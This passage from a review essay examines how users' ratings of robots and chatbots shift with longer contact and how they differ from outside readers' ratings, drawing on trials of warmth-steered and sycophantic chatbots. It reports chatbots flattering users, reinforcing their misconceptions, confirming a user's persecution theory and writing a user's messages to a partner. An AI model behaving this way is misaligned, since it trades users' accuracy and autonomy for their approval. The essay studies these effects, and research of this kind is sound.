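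An older experiment suggests that early reactions to a robot fade with longer contact. In *Living with Robots*, Koay, Syrdal and colleagues (2007) measured how close people would let a robot come. Participants sat in a house fitted out for research and pressed a button when the robot was near enough. The robot was either tall or short, and either mechanical-looking or humanoid. The 33 people who took part in the first week let the mechanical-looking robots come closer than the humanoid ones (p = 0.002).

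The researchers had the resources to follow only 12 of the 33 participants. These 12 had eight sessions of about an hour over five weeks, always with the same robot. The gap between the two appearances looked smaller in the second and fifth weeks and was no longer significant. Participants also let the robot come closer by the fifth week, when the average distance was 514 millimetres, compared with 565 in the first week and 570 in the second. This change was just short of significance (p = 0.066).

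With three people per robot, however, a gap can easily stop being significant without shrinking. Across all three measurements, the effect of appearance among the 12 participants was close to significance (p = 0.054). Koay and colleagues report no direct test of whether it faded. The apparent fading does agree with the phone experiment in the previous section, where an attractive casing stopped affecting one rating within two weeks.

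The two robot experiments may be compatible. Koay's participants spent about eight hours with their robot, probably much longer than three rounds of a game, and pressing a button as a robot approaches is a different kind of judgment from filling in a questionnaire. Researchers could test which difference matters by using both measures at several lengths of contact.

Early events may also count for more than later ones. *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot* (2020) describes repeated interactions in which a robot made errors with severe consequences on either the first or the last day. At the end, participants had to decide whether to trust the robot in a staged emergency. The loss of trust depended on when the errors had occurred, which the researchers link to participants' first impressions. Two evaluators could therefore see the same good and bad behaviour for the same length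 of time and judge it differently because it came in a different order.

### More than one kind of novelty

The term "novelty" may be too broad. Abendschein, Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, interviewed nine students who had lived with a robot kitten for six weeks during the pandemic. The kitten purrs, meows and moves its paws when someone strokes its back, but it can't learn. From the interviews, they distinguished three kinds of novelty: what people imagine before the robot arrives, the newness of the technology, and the newness of the relationship.

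Different kinds of novelty need not fade together. An owner can discover in an afternoon everything a toy does and still be unsure what it means to have it around the house. Abendschein and colleagues argue that novelty does not simply decline as familiarity grows. They draw on research into human relationships, in which people want both surprise and predictability and move back and forth between them.

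Their evidence supports the distinction better than it supports the claim about how the distinction changes over time. They interviewed each student once, after the six weeks, so their account of the early period relies on the students' memories. Eight of the 17 people in the wider project did not give an interview in the time available.

A robot can seem partly new again even after long contact. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed older people with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. When the researchers replaced one participant's robot with a unit that looked identical, its count of days since first activation reset, and the participant was confused. A person in an 18-month study may therefore have spent less than 18 months with what they regard as the same robot.

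Longer contact may also change when people value a feature, which an average rating can hide. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026), six blind people walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot in three sessions over three weeks. One button made the robot describe the surroundings, and another made it ask people in the way to move.

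At first, participants often asked for descriptions out of curiosity, but later they asked when they needed particular information. They also increasingly let the robot speak for them in noisy or crowded places, while still speaking for themselves in quiet ones. Earlier studies had found that users preferred to take over when a robot got stuck, but those studies differed from this one in more than length, and six people are too few to establish how common the change is. Still, a designer who relied on a first session might have left out the button that asks people to move, which these users came to find most useful in a crowd.

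## Chatbot trials lasting weeks

The long-term robot studies often followed a dozen people or fewer. Chatbot researchers can recruit thousands, who take part from home, and can change one trait of a chatbot while keeping most others the same. Kirk and colleagues did both in a trial close to the one needed to test the weighting link. They randomly varied a conspicuous trait and followed people's ratings of it for a month.

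### One model at five levels of warmth

The trait was relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses simulated emotions, claims experiences it can't have had and acts as if it were invested in the user. A relationship-avoiding one is formal and impersonal. For short, these are the warm and cold versions.

Developers usually create such differences with written instructions, but it is hard to make an instruction exactly half as strong, and users can talk a chatbot out of following it. Kirk and colleagues instead used a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer before producing each word. From thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies, the researchers computed a fixed list of numbers, $v$, that makes warm replies more likely when they add it at one layer and less likely when they subtract it. If $h$ is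 what the layer normally passes on, the steered model passes on

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the dose. The trial used five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) of the same vector in one model, Llama-3.1-70B.

In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose with the dose, while the replies stayed about as coherent. Scores on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's. But sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. The warm versions were probably more agreeable too, so the trial can't fully separate the two traits.

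The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, whose age, gender and ethnicity matched the census. Each talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated UK policy. For half of the participants, the chatbot could draw on summaries of their earlier conversations. After each conversation, they rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between versions. Dropout is therefore a much less likely explanation for these results than for those with the robot rabbit.

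Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. They came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparing the studies gives weaker evidence than comparing versions.

### What a month did to the ratings

After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time, which a fading novelty effect alone would not explain.

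Ratings of helpfulness were almost identical. The warm versions scored 0.2 points higher on average, with a margin of error of about two points either way, and the gap did not change significantly over the month. People who enjoyed a warm chatbot more did not conclude it was more useful.

The chatbots were most engaging at a warmth dose of 0.5 and less engaging at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that almost-human robots can cause. They also scored 100 chatbot models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose each year, and the typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, not far below the most engaging dose.

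These results are direct evidence for the weighting link. The chatbot's warmth stayed fixed and largely the same people kept rating it, but it had less and less effect on how engaging they found the chatbot. Because contact narrowed the difference in ratings between versions, it could also change which behaviours training rewards.

The warm versions were still rated higher after 20 sessions, so a developer choosing between a warm chatbot and a cold one would make the same choice on the first day and the last. Longer contact might matter more to a developer adjusting the dose of warmth, $\lambda$. In an invented example, warmth adds $8\lambda - 8\lambda^2$ points to a first rating, which is highest at a dose of 0.5. If a month of contact takes away $4\lambda$ points, the best dose falls to 0.25. Training on the later ratings would then produce a less warm chatbot, although some warmth would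 still raise ratings. The published curve averages over the whole month, so it doesn't show how far the real peak moved.

The gap may also have narrowed because people's standards shifted. Each person talked to only one version, and may gradually have come to judge how engaging it was by what they were used to. Ratings of the warm and cold versions would then converge even if people's enjoyment had not changed. The helpfulness ratings can't rule this out, because they did not differ between versions to begin with. Letting people try both versions side by side at the end of the month would help to settle the question.

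Users rated how engaging and helpful the chatbot was, but nobody checked whether its advice was sound. Other research gives some reason to worry about this omission. *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in *Nature* in which models trained to be friendly made more errors when giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy theories, especially when the user seemed vulnerable. The steered model's scores on knowledge tests mostly didn't drop, so the loss of accuracy may depend on how developers make a chatbot warm.

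Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on short-term preferences may explain why current chatbots are already so sociable. Their trial makes this plausible by showing that short-term ratings tend to favour sociable chatbots, but it did not test the explanation, because nobody trained a model on these ratings.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler can keep playing while enjoying it less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking with the ratings people gave after each conversation. They measured wanting mainly with a weekly question about how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over.

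| Measure | Warm versions minus cold versions | Change in the difference over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness (0–100) | +7.4 | shrank |
| Helpfulness (0–100) | +0.2, not significant | no significant change |
| Feeling understood and connected (0–100) | +10.3 | shrank |
| Sadness that the conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 | grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 | compared only at the end |
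| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00, not significant | compared only at the end |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant | compared only at the end |

On average, people came to enjoy the warm versions less but grew more attached to them. Their wellbeing did not improve. The margin of error on emotional health was only 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a worthwhile benefit from warmth is unlikely, at least within a month. People's mood was better just after a conversation with a warm version, but this improvement also faded over the sessions.

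The evidence on attachment is less uniform than the averages suggest. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose their chatbot. To test behaviour, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them stay for extra, unpaid time to say goodbye. About 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, but did not differ significantly on average between the warm and cold versions.

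In 23% of people, liking for the chatbot fell while wanting it rose, but in 45% both rose. These groups reflect only the direction of each person's trends, however slight. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The word "attachment" also needs care. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies found that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but did not find that these bonds amount to psychological attachment or addiction.

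In the trial, longer exposure also seems to have changed what people wanted, which complicates the idea that it simply makes someone a better judge. The formal models assume that the judge's values are fixed and that exposure supplies information. A single session with a warm version had no significant effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, whereas a month of sessions raised it by about six points. The month of sessions also made people more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious.

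A developer who waits four weeks before asking for feedback could therefore get opposite signals from two reasonable questions. Users' answers to "How engaging was that?" would favour warmth less than on the first day, while their answers to "Would you like more of this?" might favour it more. A developer whose app learns from whether people return is in effect asking the second question.

### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

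A chatbot can also please people by taking their side. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone, which separates agreement from warmth better than the steering vector did. Most of the suggested topics involved a doubtful decision, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so uncritical support could do harm.

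People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than people who used the other two, and rated their conversations as more helpful. Both differences lasted all three weeks, and the gap in feeling understood between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots grew. This is evidence against a general version of the weighting link, in which more contact weakens the appeal of any pleasing trait.

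It also conflicts with the previous trial, in which people felt less understood over time, especially with the warm versions. The trials used different models, topics and numbers of sessions, so the conflict has several possible explanations. One is that a joke or an expression of concern becomes familiar, whereas agreement applies to a new problem each time. But the warm versions of Llama were probably also more sycophantic, and people still tired of them.

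The sycophantic chatbot did not bring the benefits that usually come with feeling understood. Compared with the neutral chatbot, it did not make people feel more understood by other people or more willing to admit that they might be wrong, and emotional wellbeing did not differ between the two groups. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with others. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, and this comparison alone can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

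Preference moved the other way. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. This shift appeared early in the trial.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold a short conversation with each of the three versions and then choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. This preference appeared after only short conversations, and nothing in the longer trial suggests that more contact would have corrected it.

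### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 28-day trial, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick both AI and humans, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

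| Assigned conversations | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

All three groups had the same minimum contact time, but the non-personal group hardly changed, so contact time alone doesn't explain the shift. The shift depended on what people talked about. It was also larger among people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often, though this is only a correlation. The groups started at different levels despite random assignment, and the researchers adjusted for this.

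Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial, the analysis includes the 981 who kept up with the conversations and surveys. The table compares the same people before and after, but they were unusually persistent users. Long-term ratings of a commercial chatbot probably also overrepresent persistent users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study of social chatbots, found that people who used a chatbot more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using one at the follow-up.

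The preference figures don't show whether people benefited, because a shift towards AI might mean that they had found a useful source of support or that they had formed a habit. Shi and colleagues measured stated choices, not whom people actually turned to, and every participant used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without a chatbot. An earlier report on the same trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), covers outcomes such as loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use.

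Much shorter contact can also change an evaluator's preferences. In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

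Only people who had wanted an AI rated it clearly higher than the human strangers. An automated check found its replies just as empathetic towards people who had wanted a human, so the difference in ratings probably came from the raters. A company that collects ratings from its own chatbot's users is mostly asking people who chose to use it, and could overestimate how well the same replies would suit everyone else.

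### Five days with a personalised chatbot

A chatbot that remembers its user might gain the most from repeated contact. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a questionnaire the user had filled in, and the third started each day with no information about the user.

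People noticed the personalisation, but most of their ratings were the same without it. With all three versions, perceived closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, and perceived competence and usefulness by 0.14 each. The version without memory could not improve its knowledge of the user, yet people rated it as increasingly competent. Ratings of the robot Pepper rose in much the same way. As with Pepper, users may have learned how to talk to the chatbot, or later topics may have suited it better. A developer therefore shouldn't take rising ratings as evidence that memory is working without comparing them with ratings of a version that has no memory.

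This trend is the opposite of the one for the warm versions of Llama, which became less engaging over 20 sessions. Five days may cover only an early period when people are growing more comfortable with the chatbot, and usefulness and engagingness are different measures. The study also excluded people who did not complete all five sessions, about a tenth of those who began.

Personalisation did have some effect on people's willingness to follow the chatbot's advice. After the first session, people with either personalised version were less willing to follow it. The version with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on yet, so Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its instructions on how to personalise were responsible. Willingness to follow advice then rose with all three versions, and fastest with the questionnaire-based one.

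It is unknown whether people were right to become more willing, because the study did not track how the advice affected their relationships. In a separate task, the chatbot made some suggestions that were impossible to carry out, and people with personalised versions accepted no more of these than the others did. Users of the version with memory and the version without personalisation became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but users of the questionnaire-based version did not. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot drawing on questionnaire answers seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend.

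### Benefits and costs that users don't notice

Users can also underrate a chatbot that works. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of an exercise coach that differed in how much empathy they expressed. Thirteen people used all three over six weeks. They struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful, but their reported step counts rose more with the empathetic ones.

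If that pattern holds up in a larger sample, a developer who trained on the ratings would remove a feature that helped people exercise. With 13 people, a few good weeks could have produced it. Still, empathy may have helped people exercise here, though the other trials might suggest that it is just for show.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), by contrast, reports a benefit from a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing. People who had the app reported more positive emotions than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations at week four and 0.33 at week six. The general-purpose chatbots in the other trials were not designed to improve wellbeing, which may explain why people could enjoy them without becoming happier.

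The downsides can be equally hard to notice. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Participants knew they had given up AI, which may have influenced their answers.

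Of these users, 84.4% used AI most often for productivity rather than for company, and some said that they had asked other people for help when they were without it. Someone rating an answer about a spreadsheet is unlikely to consider the conversation with a colleague that it replaced.

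## Comparisons of chatbot users with outside readers

The weeks-long trials relied mainly on what users said about their own conversations, whereas paid raters usually read answers to questions that other people asked. To test whether this difference affects the ratings, researchers ask users to rate their own conversations, then ask outsiders to read the transcripts and answer the same rating questions.

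Chatbot users and outside readers judge the same text, so this design varies the judge's role much as filming from two angles varies physical position. However, users also know what they were hoping for, how long each reply took and what they did next. A gap between first-party judgments (from people who took part) and third-party judgments (from people who only read or watched) may therefore come from the judges' distance from the conversation or from differences in what they know. It may also arise because two people have different tastes, so researchers need to know how much readers disagree with one another.

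### Empathetic chatbots and their readers

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) used 1,920 conversations with four chatbots, most of them designed to respond with empathy. Paid participants had been given an emotion and a situation to act out over six turns, and had then rated the chatbot. Three outsiders later read each conversation and rated it on the same questions.

The readers hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating. Their ratings correlated at only 0.32 with the users' ratings of the same conversations. Users' ratings differed clearly between chatbots and also depended on whether the situation was happy or unhappy. Readers' ratings distinguished only one chatbot from the others and did not differ significantly between happy and unhappy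 situations (p = 0.35).

Some of this weakness is probably noise rather than blindness. If any two readers' scores correlate at about 0.11, the average of three readers has a reliability of only about 0.27, which limits how well it can match anything else. Assuming that the published correlation used such averages, the correlation for a very large panel of readers would be roughly

$$\frac{0.32}{\sqrt{0.27}} \approx 0.6$$

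By this rough estimate, readers as a group may pick up much more of the users' experience than any single reader does, but a large part of it would still be missing from their ratings.

GPT-4's ratings matched the users' more closely than the human readers' did, with a correlation of 0.58. This doesn't show that a language model understands conversations better than people do, because Svikhnushina and Pu had given GPT-4 detailed instructions from an earlier project that aimed to imitate users' ratings. A program that applies one standard throughout also avoids much of the noise from mixing strict and lenient readers.

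The readers' scores agreed more closely with the users' when averaged over many conversations. The averages correlated at 0.97, although the correlation between the two rank orders was only 0.61 (p = 0.11), because the readers detected large differences between chatbots but mixed up the order of similar ones. A developer who wants to discard a bad chatbot could therefore rely on readers. RLHF is harder for them because it usually compares two answers from the same model, which may be very similar.

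The chatbots were also much weaker than current ones, and the users were playing roles. Someone who has lost a job would know more about what they needed than a participant pretending to have lost one, so the gap between real users and outside readers might be wider.

Averaging ratings from more readers improves reliability more for some questions than for others. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. With about five readers per conversation, reliability was 0.69 for both satisfaction and the accuracy of the recommendations, but only 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for how human the recommender seemed.

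The readers rated each conversation on 18 qualities and typically spent little more than two minutes on it. Many of their ratings reflected one general impression, so a conversation that scored well on satisfaction usually scored well on trust too. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect. The study had no ratings from the people who had received the recommendations, so it can't show whether the readers were right.

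### What a transcript leaves out

A search assistant seems easier for outside readers to judge than an empathetic listener. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024), 51 users asked questions of their own over 45 days, and another 25 people played the assistant and looked up the answers. The users rated their satisfaction from 0 to 4, and groups of three readers later estimated it from the transcripts.

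Readers and users gave a conversation the same score only a third of the time. Many of the mismatches were between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", and merging those two grades raised agreement to 62%.

The researchers then gave the readers several chances to revise their scores, first alone, then after seeing one another's scores, and finally after meeting to discuss the cases they still disagreed on. The readers' agreement with one another rose from slightly below chance (−0.13) to almost perfect (0.96), but their exact agreement with the users stayed between 31% and 38% at every stage. Taking a majority vote among the original readers would also have lost information. When two readers gave the same score and the third differed, the user's score matched the third reader's in 37% of conversations.

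Chu and colleagues looked closely at 33 conversations where the user's score and the readers' score were at least two grades apart.

| Reason for the lower score | User scored lower | Readers scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| answers too short | 8 | 2 |
| answers too long | 3 | 0 |
| answers off the point | 2 | 1 |
| other problems, such as slow, rude or outdated replies | 8 | 0 |
| user had the same complaint but gave a high score | 0 | 1 |
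| no reason given | 8 | 0 |

Length was the most common reason, and complaints about short answers outnumbered complaints about long ones by ten to three. Length can sway judges for worse reasons in large collections of chatbot ratings, but here the users often hadn't received enough information. In 29 of the 33 cases, the user was less satisfied than the outside reader. A reader can easily miss that an answer left out the one thing the user needed or took a long time to arrive.

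Users and outside readers can also interpret the same question differently. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) asked people who had chatted with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B how similar the chatbot's style was to their own. Three outside readers rated the similarity in 96 of the 314 conversations. The correlation between users' and readers' ratings was −0.28 for conversations about emotional experiences and 0.01 for those about factual topics. Neither differs significantly from zero.

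In one conversation about tax returns, the chatbot used casual words like "Ah" and "huh", while the user began rather formally and later became more casual. Readers gave the pair 4.33 out of 5 for similarity, but the user gave 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user remembered the mismatch and the effort of adapting, whereas the readers noticed that the two styles had converged.

Users' similarity ratings correlated with how much they liked the conversation, at 0.75 and 0.67. This could be another halo effect, since people who enjoy a conversation may conclude that the other party talks like them, so the correlations don't show that users are better judges of style. GPT-4o's similarity scores correlated at only 0.17 with the users' in both kinds of conversation, so a language model isn't always a good substitute for the user.

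Outside readers have the most difficulty judging changes inside the user. *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested chatbots that try to calm people down in heated online arguments. Participants played the person being moderated and then rated the chatbot, and other people rated the finished conversations. Users and readers gave similar scores for whether the moderator's comments were fair and specific. But for the GPT-4 moderators, readers saw less of an effect than users did on how cooperative and respectful the user had become (p < 0.05).

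Readers also rated the weakest moderators higher than users did, so the moderators' scores were closer together. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, smaller differences give training a weaker signal. Cho and colleagues conclude that users feel an influence that doesn't show in their messages. But the readers may have been partly right, because if a user feels more respectful but keeps writing rude messages, the other people in the discussion will notice only the messages.

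### A comparison that found no gap

In one recent comparison, the judge's role made almost no difference. *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that translate spoken English into Portuguese. An English speaker recorded a short request, such as a question for a pharmacist, and a system translated it. A Portuguese speaker answered questions about the translation, and a bilingual checker marked the answers. The English speaker then rated how satisfied they were with the translation, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it in real life.

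About a fifth of the speakers dropped out between the recording and the survey, so the researchers recruited other people to rate those translations. This gave them 1,358 ratings from people who had made the recording and 380 from people who hadn't. After adjustments for translation quality and other differences, the two groups' ratings differed by 0.009 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.87). The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.11 points either way, so the study was large enough to detect a sizeable difference. The researchers didn't choose at random which speakers would be replaced, but this is unlikely to have hidden a large effect of having made the recording.

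The speakers had little relevant information that their replacements lacked. They had read out a passage that someone else had written, so they had no private purpose. Portuguese wasn't among the main criteria for selecting speakers, and the researchers assumed that the speakers couldn't check the translation. Whether the message got through depended on details such as a medicine's name or dose, and everyone saw the same report of which details the listener had understood.

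Seeing that report affected the ratings more than the judge's role did. The speakers rated each translation before and after seeing the report, and their average rating fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points, depending on the group. An outside reader may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for the user when the purpose is explicit and the outcome is on record, as with a booking or a set of directions. It would be much harder for a reader to judge an attempt to console someone.

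### When users overrate the help they receive

So far, outside readers' ratings have mostly been judged by how closely they match users' ratings. That makes sense for satisfaction, but users may be wrong about how useful a chatbot was. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared users' opinions with their results. In the study, 350 people each spent half an hour on one of five crosswords with help from one of four early language models, then rated the model's fluency and helpfulness from 1 to 5.

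| Model | Fluency | Helpfulness | Letters correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 3.65 | 3.14 | 63% |
| TextBabbage | 3.14 | 2.27 | 47% |
| Jumbo | 2.30 | 2.20 | 56% |
| Davinci | 2.26 | 1.92 | 55% |

Users rated TextDavinci the most helpful on all five puzzles, but its users filled in significantly more correct letters on only one. On another puzzle, TextDavinci's users did worse than users of the less fluent models. TextBabbage's users had the least accurate grids overall, yet they rated it about as helpful as Jumbo's users rated Jumbo.

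Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook fluent, confident errors for help. When asked who won the 2018 football World Cup, for example, TextBabbage answered the United States. Rewarding such answers would fit the suspicion about conspicuous features, except that the judges misled by fluency were users who had spent half an hour with the model. No group solved the crosswords without a model, so the experiment can't show whether the models helped or hindered people. Each person also used only one model, so they couldn't compare it with another.

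Users noticed some wrong answers when they conflicted with crossing words, and one person learned to ask a question in different ways before trusting the reply. In a separate quiz experiment, the models that users rated most favourably tended to produce better scores. Testing the models without users was also misleading. An outsider who graded only the models' own answers about nutrition would have rejected TextBabbage, which gave the worst ones, but people who used it as an assistant on those questions did as well as those who used TextDavinci.

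The evidence that the crossword users were mistaken came from an answer key. An outside reader without the key might have found TextBabbage's confident replies just as convincing. To correct such mistakes, an outside judge needs knowledge or a test that the user lacks, not just distance from the conversation.

### Flattery that users don't notice

An outside reader may have another advantage when a chatbot flatters a user, because the flattery isn't about the reader. People often flatter one another in front of others, who may ridicule them for it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) points out that a chatbot's flattery usually has no such audience, so nobody is there to correct the impression it leaves. An outside reader could serve as that audience.

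Flattery can measurably harm users without their noticing. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners used chatbots to find faults in machine-learning programs. Those who used the highly sycophantic version performed poorly, as it reinforced their misconceptions and encouraged them to rely on it too much. Most participants said they hadn't noticed the sycophancy, so their satisfaction would have been a poor guide to whether the programs worked.

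In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared automated tests of a chatbot with users' ratings of the same chatbot. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions to create an objective version, two sycophantic versions and an ordinary one. All four did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version ended with 82% of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 60% and the most sycophantic one with 9%.

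Two hundred people each talked to one version of the chatbot about topics such as a four-day working week. They rated the objective version lowest for respect, at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and were also less satisfied with it. They gave the ordinary and sycophantic versions similar ratings, although the tests had found them very different.

These users did not necessarily prefer falsehood. They had little chance to see the chatbot abandon a fact, because their topics had no correct answer and a typical discussion lasted only three or four exchanges. The tests covered far more, with thousands of questions and a challenge to each answer. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so users may have disliked the tone.

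In a second experiment, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with a chatbot's feedback. An AI grader that wasn't told which version of the chatbot each person had used found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails (p = 0.96). The outside measures therefore favoured the objective version on one task and were neutral on another.

Real conversations show a similar split between users and an outside judge. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, take over their moral judgments or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs. In some severe cases, the chatbot confirmed a user's theory that others were persecuting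 them, or wrote every message that a user sent to a partner.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those that an outside system judged to carry a moderate or severe risk of harm were rated positively more often than usual. The system had no information about what each user valued, so some of those users may have been right to be pleased. But approval was lower than usual where there were signs that users had already adopted someone else's value judgments or acted against their own. Some people sent messages the chatbot had written and later regretted it, saying the words weren't really theirs. The outside system had a warning sign before those users saw the consequences.

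### Matching the judge to the question

Users who judge their own conversations know what they wanted and how they reacted. The tenant with the missing deposit knows whether an answer dealt with their situation and whether they felt able to write the letter. No transcript contains all of this, and an outside reader who guesses will often rely on a general impression. The studies give good reason to ask the user about these things.

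The tenant asked because they didn't know the deadline, so they can't easily judge whether the chatbot gave the right one. An ordinary outside reader may not know either, but a housing lawyer could tell at once. The tenant's involvement becomes a disadvantage if they have left a hole in the wall and the chatbot assures them that the landlord is being unreasonable. They have a reason to want that to be true, and a reader with no money at stake may be quicker to ask about the hole.

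This reverses part of the original suspicion that distant judges are the ones fooled by appearances. A developer could ask users whether an answer met their needs, and use experts or a test of the result to check whether it was correct.

Some users can also take the outsider's position themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who detected ChatGPT's flattery by pretending to be someone else, comparing its answers with other sources, or asking about things they already knew, such as the true quality of their own writing. Their comments can't show how common such checks are, because people who write about a chatbot's flattery have already noticed it. But users could make these checks without long experience of the chatbot, as long as they had something to compare its praise with. In the choice experiment by Ibrahim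 and colleagues, people who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who picked the sycophantic one to say that theirs gave the most objective advice.

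## What recorded chatbot ratings reward

Researchers can also study evaluators using the millions of judgments that developers and public websites have already recorded. In the deposit example, answer B was longer than A and had headings, links and a more confident tone, so a single rating doesn't show which of these led the rater to choose it. Across thousands of answers, these features occur in different combinations, so analysts can estimate how much each adds to the score.

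### From ratings to weights

Analysts take several answers to the same question, all with ratings from the same person, and measure features such as word count by computer. They then look for the weights that best predict the ratings. Chen and colleagues (October 2026) model the rating of answer $j$ in conversation $c$ as

$$s_{cj} = \alpha_c + \sum_k \beta_k x_{cjk} + \mu + \pi + \varepsilon_{cj}$$

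Here $x_{cjk}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in the answer, and $\beta_k$ is the weight on that feature. To keep other factors from distorting the weights, the baseline $\alpha_c$ adjusts for strict raters and hard questions, $\mu$ for the model that wrote the answer, and $\pi$ for the answer's position on the screen. The error term $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains unexplained.

The weight on length is the number of points a longer answer gains over a shorter one that matches it on every other measured feature. It also absorbs the effect of anything the analysts didn't measure that tends to accompany length. Suppose each useful fact is worth $\gamma$ points to raters, and longer answers contain $\delta$ more useful facts on average. If nobody counted the facts, then

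$$\text{estimated weight on length} = \beta_{\text{length}} + \gamma\delta$$

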